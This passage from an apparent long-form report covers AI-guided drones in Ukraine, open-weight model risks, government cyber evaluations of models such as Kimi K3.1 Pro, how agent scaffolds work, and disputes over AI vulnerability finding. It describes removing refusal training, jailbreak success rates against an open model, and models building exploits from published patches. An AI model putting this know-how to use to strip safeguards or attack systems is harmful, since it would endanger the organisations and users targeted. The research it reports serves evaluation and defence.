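Price does not limit the use of these modules. A Vyriy-10 drone with TFL-1 already fitted costs 18,500 hryvnias, about $440, according to Defence Matters. *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500* (Amir, 2026) describes a larger model in the $500 class, also with AI terminal guidance, that reportedly hit Russian logistics 110 km away. The $600 drone in the example above is, if anything, expensive.

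Many units counter jamming by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable instead of adding machine vision. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that these drones now make up 70% of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Unlike software that takes over for the last 500 metres, a cable protects the link for the whole flight and lets the pilot search for a target and change course until impact.

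### Who chooses the target

In early 2025 CSIS found no fully autonomous systems on the battlefield in Ukraine. Software helped with navigation, recognition and the final approach, but people decided what to attack. This is still true of most AI-guided drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation that August, reported that both sides had used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen. The Fourth Law's testers also told NPR that people select the targets.

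The main exception so far is a Russian strike on 6 July 2026. Operators sent a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Software picked the exact target, probably the propane tanks that its developers had trained it to recognise. The drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reported that Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, called it the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians.

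The evidence that no pilot was involved comes from Ukrainian officials and specialists who examined the wreckage of this and similar drones. They found cameras but no antennas for a control link, and none of the half-dozen drones in the group was transmitting. They also found Jetson Orin computers, which Nvidia sells for uses such as robotics. The computer alone is weak evidence, because an earlier Russian drone used the same model to navigate by comparing camera images with stored maps. The code, which the Russians had left unencrypted, is stronger evidence because investigators said it listed the kinds of objects to attack. New York Times reporters saw these computers in two other drones from the attacks, but their article didn't show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

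Whether this counts as full autonomy depends on what "target" means. People chose the petrol station, and the software chose what to hit there. A cruise missile with preset coordinates also flies without a pilot, but its operators know where it is supposed to land. The Molniya's operators knew only the site and the type of object, and without a radio link they couldn't call off the attack when people came into view.

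Ukraine is moving in the same direction. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said its forces were testing drones that select targets independently in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza knew of no reported deaths from those tests. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) describes another drone in Ukrainian service, the Bumblebee, made by a company that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt owns. The drone can pick out a particular target, lock on and strike with or without a pilot. The last stage of The Fourth Law's plan is drones that take off, find a target, bomb it and return without help. President Zelensky has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

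The International Committee of the Red Cross strongly opposes AI weapons that operate without human involvement, while some experts argue that they are safer, according to El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026). The safety argument has some force in a war where human pilots have deliberately hunted civilians, but it depends on software that recognises legitimate targets and is built to avoid civilian ones. The Molniya's developers had apparently trained it to find propane tanks in a city.

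A state program that had been testing AI-guided Molniyas since May carried out the strike, but the most important component was a commercial computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian investigators have found the same model in four families of Russian weapons, including a cruise missile whose module dated from March 2025, when sweeping export restrictions were already in force. Nvidia says it doesn't sell the modules in Russia, but that resellers offer them widely and it can't track where each one goes.

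## Open-weight models as parts

An open-weight model can be sent as a file, whereas someone had to buy each of the Nvidia computers in Russia's drones and get it past export restrictions. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, takes up 1.4 terabytes, according to Forkast, so it fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

### What a download includes

Someone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer seeing any requests, train it further for a particular job and pass copies to other people. The developer can't take it back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the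 old one. OpenAI couldn't undo the release of gpt-oss-120b in this way, because it is an open-weight model, downloaded more than 3 million times a month. The company could stop offering the file, but every existing copy would still work.

Storing a large model is much easier than running it. To answer at a useful speed, a computer needs to hold the weights in fast memory, and Kimi K3 would fill 18 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. Few amateurs own that much hardware. They can rent the chips or pay a hosting company to run the model, but then another business has their payment details and could cut them off. Smaller models avoid this problem but reach a given level of capability later. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card lag the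 best models by a year or less.

### Which safeguards survive release

A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor use, filter requests and answers, cut off customers, and repair or withdraw the model. All of this depends on requests passing through servers the company controls. A developer can publish a filter alongside open weights, but anyone running the model can leave the filter out.

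The safeguards that remain in an open-weight model are those built into its weights. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. Users can often reverse refusal training with a little more training. Restoring missing knowledge is harder, but Casper and colleagues note that enough further training can undo any safeguard.

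Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much danger refusals conceal. They took ten models from Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 families, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, and compared the originals with versions whose refusals they had removed. For each version they estimated "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying two numbers:

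- accuracy, the share of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry or hacking that the model got right
- compliance, the share of openly dangerous requests that it answered

The safety gap is the score without safeguards minus the score with them.

In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest. Removing refusals barely changed accuracy but raised compliance from under 5% for most of the original models to as much as 95%. At those rates, the largest model's score would rise from 0.04 to 0.81, and the smallest model's from 0.03 to 0.52. The increase is greater for larger models because they are more accurate, while refusals keep the original scores close to zero.

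The scores are better for comparing models than for judging how dangerous any of them is. A model could score 0.25 by guessing at random among four answers. The method also assumes that a model handles a dangerous request as well as it handles a harmless quiz. Further training lowered accuracy on ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although directly altering the weights caused no such drop. Meta and Alibaba released all of these models before 2025, and neither company had designed them to resist tampering.

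### How far open models trail

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, with earlier closed models.

The models attempted 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a weak cipher. AISI rated 18 of the tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best models released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

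AISI also used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with a newer Claude model until step 11 and then stalled.

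From these results AISI concluded that open models trailed by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even at release. V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was therefore more than seven months.

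A full run on the network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. One Claude run therefore cost as much as about 70 runs with V4-Pro, DeepSeek's model, but extra runs don't help if they all stall at the same step. AISI's other price comparison avoids this problem because it uses only tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models through other providers.

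AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably slightly underestimated their abilities. The simulated network was also easier than a real one, with no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The study came too early to show how soon open models would match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in April.

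### Newer open models

Kimi K3 improved on GLM-5.2 within weeks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2, and completed the attack in one of ten runs. The best US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 was much further behind at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. The US models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

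The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. That is the right way to compare ability, but an attacker can't normally rent a closed model without its safeguards. If the newest closed model blocks an attacker's requests, an open model that is six months behind may help them more, so the lag that matters to an attacker can be shorter than the measured one.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 capable. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the most Irregular had recorded for an open model, according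 to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, with its weights due by early November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new ranges with stronger defences. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, starting inside a small company network with antivirus software, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 did so in 2. Starting outside a tougher version of the network, without a password, Kimi succeeded once in 10 attempts and Mythos 5 did not succeed at all.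 With so few attempts, these differences don't show that either model is better.

Both models failed all 12 attempts on the hardest range, a well-secured network with no known way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models had broken into it in every completed run.

Each successful Kimi run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, an attacker would pay about $140 per break-in at a success rate of 3 in 10, and $420 at 1 in 10. Kimi also refused none of the tasks. Its safety gap on them was close to zero because an attacker would have had no refusals to remove.

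| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, narrow tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, narrow tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| AISI, The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, combined cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4½ months |

The tests differ too much to show whether the lag between closed and open-weight models is still shrinking, but in all of them it is well under a year. The lag is measured from a closed model's release, so it leaves out models that laboratories haven't released.

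### What the delay gives defenders

An improviser can download Kimi K3.1 Pro in an afternoon but couldn't have built it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes training the model on hundreds of kinds of task. To do this, the company reworked everything from its training software to the simulated environments used in training. Moonshot may also depend on its competitors' models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested that Kimi K3 might be weak at exploits because of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

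Improvisers depend on such companies, which counts against the origin version of the claim, at least for the model itself. This dependence also gives defenders warning, because they can see from the best closed models roughly what anyone will be able to download some months later.

Anthropic used that interval deliberately. In April 2026 it limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. GLM-5.3 was released four months later.

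Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it and they install the fix, so even months of warning help little if the attack comes before the update. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model built working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Loading a malicious web page was enough to let the attacker read files and steal saved passwords.

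The value of a delay also depends on how quickly people can build a defence. A browser company can release a fix in days, while a hospital with old equipment may need years to replace it. Vaccine factories take longer than six months to build, so a six-month delay would give less protection against a biological threat than against a software flaw.

The lag also varies in length. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months for general ability since January 2026, which is shorter than its estimate for hacking. Developers may be able to lengthen the lag in biology by removing dangerous material from the training data. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which such filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats, though one attempt with gpt-oss failed. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much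 of the same knowledge.

### Benefits of open release

Private use of open models worries security officials, but a hospital or law firm might want it so that they can process confidential records without sending them to an AI company. Users can also adapt the model to their own work, pay only for computing, and keep using the same model if the developer's plans change. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which some safety work requires. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier, and note that open release spreads power beyond a few companies.

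Defenders use open models as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

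Both are probably right about different defenders. A company with a security team can start using a new model as quickly as a gang can. But a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program would never make Anthropic's list of selected partners, so an open model may be the only strong one they can use to look for flaws. The hospital benefits from that volunteer's work only when it installs the update.

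### Limiting the supply of parts

China makes most of the world's small drone components, and since September 2023 it has required export licences for some engines, cameras and radio equipment. Ukrainian manufacturers responded by buying through intermediaries, finding other suppliers and making more parts themselves, although most still relied heavily on components from outside Ukraine and the West. Restrictions hurt manufacturers most when they rely on one source. After China imposed sanctions on the American drone company Skydio in October 2024, Skydio limited customers to one battery per drone while it looked for new suppliers.

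Such controls can matter even when buyers get around them, because buyers have to do so again for every unit. The 3 million FPV drones that Ukraine's forces received in 2025 needed about 12 million motors, so a small delay or price rise on each motor adds up. Weights and code, by contrast, can be copied at almost no cost, and one published copy can supply everyone. Artex, an open-source hacking agent, survived an attempt to take it down.

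China has proposed export controls on AI hacking tools. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported in October that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find vulnerabilities. The controls could stop a Chinese company from selling such products abroad, but they would do little about model files that people elsewhere already have. A general-purpose model that is good at hacking is also harder to classify than a dedicated hacking tool. The White House's voluntary framework, which reviews some closed models for cyber risk, doesn't cover open ones, according to The Next Web.

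Developers have the best opportunity to limit supply before they release a model. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, and the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. It still beat its predecessor and matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so the filtering reduced the danger without removing it. Developers can also offer a model through their own servers and watch how people use it before publishing the weights. Moonshot planned a gap of 11 days for Kimi K3 and about the same for K3.1 Pro. A gap of several months would give defenders much more time, but competitors could release their own weights in the meantime.

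Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". An open model exactly as capable as the best closed one would meet that standard, but defenders would not have the time to prepare that they get when open models lag behind closed ones.

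## How a scaffold turns a model into an agent

A downloaded model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro takes in text and produces text. It can write a fix for a faulty program, but by itself it can't open the file, make the change or find out whether the change worked. A scaffold, which researchers also call a harness, does those jobs. Many scaffolds are free to download.

### The loop, step by step

Suppose a library's website charges a late fee for books returned on their due date. A librarian asks a coding agent to make the site stop charging for them.

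The scaffold sends the model this goal, along with standing instructions and a list of tools, such as searching files, editing them and running programs. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, counted 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 800 in mini-SWE-agent, a free scaffold whose only tool is a command line. The model replies with a plan, perhaps to find the fee calculation, reproduce the mistake, correct it and run the website's tests. A bare model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the scaffold includes the plan in later requests.

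The model then writes a tool call, which is a request in an agreed format, to search the files for "late fee". The scaffold runs the search and adds the result to its next message, so the model can work from the library's actual code instead of guessing, as it would have to without a scaffold. The code charges for returns "on or after" the due date when it should charge only for those after it. The model requests an edit, and the scaffold makes it.

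A model can only respond to failures that the scaffold reports. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 192 failures in matched runs and found that the model itself initiated the response to 180 of them. But one scaffold, PI, set no time limit on commands, and 34 of its runs hung on a command that never finished. The model received no error message to respond to in those runs.

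The scaffold then checks the fix by running the website's tests. One test might return a book on its due date and check that the fee is zero. Without a scaffold, the model can generate a claim that the bug is fixed but can't test it. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) gave small open-weight models tasks that each required output files. In 127 of 357 runs, none of the required files existed at the end, yet 85 of those 127 runs had finished normally, with no sign of an error.

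If a test fails, the scaffold passes the error message back to the model, which tries again. Retries need limits because models get stuck. Kimi K3 repeatedly sent the OpenHands scaffold an edit request without the new text, and OpenHands stopped 48 runs because of this. For the smallest model that Wang and Huang tested, a single rule against repeating an action added 0.41 to the score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

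The conversation grows with every step, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Many scaffolds therefore replace the older part with a summary or store notes in a file. mini-SWE-agent does neither, and with one model, 11 of its 45 attempts at hard programming tasks ended because the conversation became too long for the model. The other scaffolds failed most of those tasks too.

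The scaffold can divide a bigger job among several agents. One might look for other pages that calculate fees while another writes the correction and a third reviews it. Each starts with a short conversation that contains only what it needs. If all three use the same model, though, the reviewer may well miss whatever the writer missed.

Hacking agents such as Artex run the same loop with different tools.

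### The arithmetic of long tasks

If a task has *n* steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p*, the task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A model that gets 80% of steps right will complete a ten-step task only about 11% of the time. With *k* tries per step, the chance of completing each step rises to 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the same formula that gives the chance of hitting one target with several drones. Three tries raise the 80% to 99.2%, and the chance of completing all ten steps to 92%.

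| Tries per step | Success per step | 10 steps | 32 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 11% | 0.1% | Almost 0 |
| 2 | 96% | 66% | 27% | 2% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 92% | 77% | 45% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 99% | 97% |

The middle column of results uses 32 steps because the attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, has that many. Most steps need only one try, so even with a limit of three, the average is 1.24 tries per step. Raising the success rate from 11% to 92% therefore takes about a quarter more work from the model, plus the work of running the checks.

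*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the first formula to find how many steps a task can have before the chance of finishing it falls to *s*. The answer is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*), where *p* is the accuracy on each step. For an even chance, that is about 3 steps at 80% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement in accuracy that looks trivial on a short test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long.

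All of this assumes that attempts fail independently, that the check catches every failure, and that a failed attempt does no lasting harm. The gain shrinks quickly when any of these is false.

Retries help less when attempts at the same step are not independent. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of being beyond the model, however often it tries, and the model succeeds on 89% of attempts at the other steps. Its average success rate per attempt is still about 80%, but its chance of completing ten steps is only 34% with three tries per step and 35% with unlimited tries.

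Failures can also make later failures more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as words came up, so the task required neither knowledge nor planning. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn and got worse as they went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new ones, and this happened with larger models too. Models that reason at length before answering mostly avoided the problem. For other models, a scaffold could start each retry from a record without the earlier mistakes.

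An unreliable check does similar damage. If it passes all right answers but also half of the wrong ones, three tries per step give a 30% chance of completing ten steps. If it passes only one wrong answer in ten, the chance rises to 74%. More tries barely help, because a wrong answer that passes ends the search. Even with unlimited tries, the accepted answer is right with probability *p*/(*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance that a single try is right and *f* is the share of wrong answers that pass.

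Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this on programming problems. They accepted answers that passed a standard set of tests and then applied a much stricter set. The weaker the model, the more of its accepted answers were wrong. Some models couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited tries. Once the researchers penalized each wrong answer, the best number of tries was often below ten, and for some weak models it was zero. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that extra tries didn't eliminate false positives in mathematics.

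Success is often easier to check in hacking than in programming, since a stolen password either works or doesn't. But failed attempts can have much worse consequences. An intruder who sets off an alarm may lose access for good, whereas a librarian can restore yesterday's version of the website. If one failed attempt in ten exposes the intruder, the chance of completing ten steps falls from 92% to 74%, the same drop as with a check that misses one error in ten.

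A scaffold can sometimes use voting instead of checking each answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used small models to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, it takes just over a million moves. The researchers gave each move to a fresh agent, threw out answers with warning signs such as bad formatting, and kept asking until one answer led by a set number of votes. If a model is right 80% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead gives it an 86% chance of completing ten steps correctly, even if all the wrong answers agree. This takes about five answers per step.

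Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues also assumed that someone had already divided the task into steps, which is easy for the Towers of Hanoi because it has a known solution. An agent fixing a bug or exploring an unfamiliar network has to work out the steps as it goes.

### How much scaffolds add in practice

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early estimate of how much a model improves from techniques applied after its main training, such as tools, prompts and agent scaffolds. Using published results, they calculated how much more computing power the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement as each technique. Most techniques matched the gain from more than 5 times as much training computing power, and some matched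 more than 20 times. On one programming test, an agent scaffold matched more than 10 times, though it also used about 80 times as much computing power to answer each question.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. Papers that introduce a technique also tend to highlight the tests it does well on, so the estimates probably overstate how well the techniques work in everyday use.

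A direct experiment in March 2024 found a much smaller effect from scaffolding. Researchers gave agents 195 tasks, from small programming jobs to questions that required web research. In a simple scaffold, the original version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions succeeded 30% of the time. The researchers then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step. These additions raised success to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Two ready-made open-source scaffolds did worse than the simple one.

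Later results show larger differences between scaffolds, but also between models. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, GPT-4o solved 23% of software-repair tasks in one scaffold and 39% in another. Within a single scaffold, replacing one Claude model with a newer one raised the score from 49% to 73%. The survey also found that complicated scaffolds weren't reliably better. GPT-4o's higher score came from Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps and doesn't let the model choose what to do next.

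Most such comparisons rest on a single run, but an agent's results vary from run to run. Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating a run unchanged. Changing the model altered 26%. On a larger set of tasks, most differences between scaffolds were within 5 percentage points.

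There were exceptions. A scaffold called OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when an answer was cut short. With another model, it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found a similar pattern across 570 cases. Switching from a common scaffold to the one associated with the model's own family raised a DeepSeek model's score by 4.4 points, lowered a GLM model's by 6.8, and had no clear effect on three others.

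Li and colleagues report the most striking case of models doing better in different scaffolds. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in OpenHands and 30% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. They scored only one run per task, so the smaller differences may be noise, but Claude's 27-point gap probably isn't.

Scaffolds matter most for very small models. Wang and Huang tested five scaffolds, including one they built, which outscored the others by 0.08 to 0.82 on the 0-to-1 scale. It is unclear whether the benefit keeps shrinking as models improve. They cite one study in which more capable models gained less on software repair, and another in which the most capable model gained the most.

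These newer studies compare one working scaffold with another. Without a scaffold, every model would score zero on a task that involves editing files. So the basic loop provides most of the benefit, and refining it further usually adds little for a strong model unless something is broken in how the model and scaffold work together. This helps people who improvise an agent from available parts. Averaged over four models, mini-SWE-agent, which anyone can download, came within 0.2 points of Claude Code. It was not always cheaper to run. The same work cost up to four times as much with one scaffold as with another, and the cheapest scaffold depended on the model.

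### The dispute over AISLE's claim

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described some of the flaws it had found. One was in FreeBSD, an operating system often used on servers, and a subtler one was in OpenBSD, a related system known for its security. AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, published a reply dated the same day, *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. In it, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, argued that the lasting advantage in AI security lies in "the system, not the model", by which he meant the scaffold and the security expertise built into it.

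Fort gave eight inexpensive models, most of them open-weight, only the function that contained the FreeBSD flaw. Each received one request and no tools. All eight found the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only gpt-oss-120b explained it fully, and Kimi K2 explained it partly.

Fort had already picked the right function out of the operating system, which is a large part of the work. He also supplied background and, in some cases, a hint about what to look for. He acknowledged that the results were an upper limit on what the models could do in an unaided search.

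A reader then pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in the code after FreeBSD had fixed it. Fort repeated the test three times per model. gpt-oss-120b recognised the fixed code as safe every time, but gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 called it faulty every time. Because those three gave the same verdict on both versions, finding the original flaw is weak evidence that they understood it. They don't call all code faulty, though, since all three had correctly cleared other code that only looked unsafe.

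Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the narrowing had helped. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, so it also has a commercial interest. It ran three leading closed models and two it classed as open-source, eight times each. Given the whole file with the FreeBSD flaw, the best model named the right function as its main finding in two of eight runs. Given only the function, all three closed models identified the type of flaw every time, and the better of the other two did so in seven runs. Locating the function was evidently harder than identifying the flaw in it.

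Software can do some of that narrowing by brute force. A week after Fort's first post, his *System Over Model* described a simple scanner that shows a cheap model every file in turn, then has it review its own findings over several rounds. The scanner went through about 35,000 FreeBSD files in ten hours. That scan and his other experiments that weekend together cost less than $100.

The scan left hundreds of findings. Fort examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, with help from coding assistants, and reported several real bugs, including a memory error about 26 years old. FreeBSD's developers had confirmed some of them by the time he wrote. This is good evidence that cheap models can find new flaws without anyone telling them where to look. But Fort gave no overall false-alarm rate, and the small model didn't do the final sorting alone. He also expected the scanner to miss most of the flaws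 AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* describes an outside test of Fort's scanner, using two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the known flaw. With Google's Gemma model, 30 findings passed the scanner's own review, but only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the known flaw. Gemma found that flaw in all 17 repeat runs on the file containing it, so the first miss was bad luck, while the false alarms were the more persistent problem.

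The tester then added a stage in which the same model had to trace whether an attacker could reach the faulty code, which cut the 30 findings to 5. In a separate test, this stage kept the known flaw all five times. Changing only the scaffold removed most of the noise, which supports Fort's argument, although a person still had to check the remaining findings.

Another experiment kept the same scaffold, OpenCode, and changed the model. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings with Public Models* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw, but only Opus found the one in OpenBSD. Opus found it in three runs out of three and GPT-5.4 in none, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Since the scaffold was the same, the choice of model accounts for the different results on the harder flaw.

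Evidence on Mythos Preview's own false alarms is incomplete too. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. By late May, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 91% to be real, but nobody outside Anthropic had looked at the other 21,119. The 91% rate is far better than one in 30, though a fair comparison would need the same code and reviewers. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objected that without the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output, outsiders can't tell whether the published examples are typical.

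People who have used Mythos Preview on their own software say it produces fewer false reports. The maintainer of the data transfer program curl received a report of about twenty bugs with "barely any false positives", according to daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Earlier AI tools had led to more fixes in curl, but they had easier bugs to find. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found that models asked to look for bugs will report some whether or not any exist, and called Mythos Preview a clear improvement.

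Fort's experiments show that many cheap models can recognise a fairly simple flaw once something has narrowed the search, and that an inexpensive scanner can do part of the narrowing. They don't show that the system matters more than the model. Testing that would require varying both on the same code and comparing the effects. His critics are right that search and sorting are much of the job, and that strong models still do better than weak ones on subtle flaws. Fort also didn't have the models build a working attack. AISLE later reported three FreeBSD security advisories of its own in the same release cycle as three credited to Anthropic, but said it didn't claim to match Mythos Preview at building attacks.

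False alarms also make more work for defenders than for attackers. A volunteer maintainer has to read every report, while an attacker needs only one real flaw and can discard the rest if an automatic test shows which ones work.

### When a scaffold can replace model ability

A scaffold can make up for a weaker model when the model sometimes gets the step right, its answers can be checked, and failed tries have little consequence. A model that finds a flaw only 5% of the time has a 95% chance of finding it at least once in 60 independent tries. If each try costs a hundredth as much as one with a stronger model, all 60 cost less than a single try with the stronger model. Searching a copy of published code for flaws on one's own computer fits these conditions well, because nobody else notices the failures.

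Retries can't help with a step that the model never gets right. None of Fort's models produced the method Mythos Preview had used to get around a size limit in its FreeBSD attack. Some produced other methods, but he didn't test them. Kimi K3.1 Pro may also have faced such a step on AISI's hardest network, since it failed all 12 attempts while GPT-6 Astra broke in every time. But 12 failures don't prove that a model can never succeed, because one with a 5% chance per attempt would fail 12 times in a row more than half the time.

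Someone with a private copy of that network could keep trying and find out. Against a real company, sixty noisy attempts would probably alert the defenders long before one succeeded, so the attacker needs a model that gets most steps right the first time. The easiest way to get one may be to wait for the next open-weight release and use it in the same scaffold.

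## Artex: an open-source hacking agent in wide use

Artex is a free scaffold for hacking that has no model of its own. The operator connects a model and can replace it whenever a better one comes out. One developer wrote Artex for penetration testing, in which an organisation has someone break into its computers to find the weak points. Within weeks of its release in summer 2026, people were using it on organisations that had not agreed to be tested.

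### From release to official warnings

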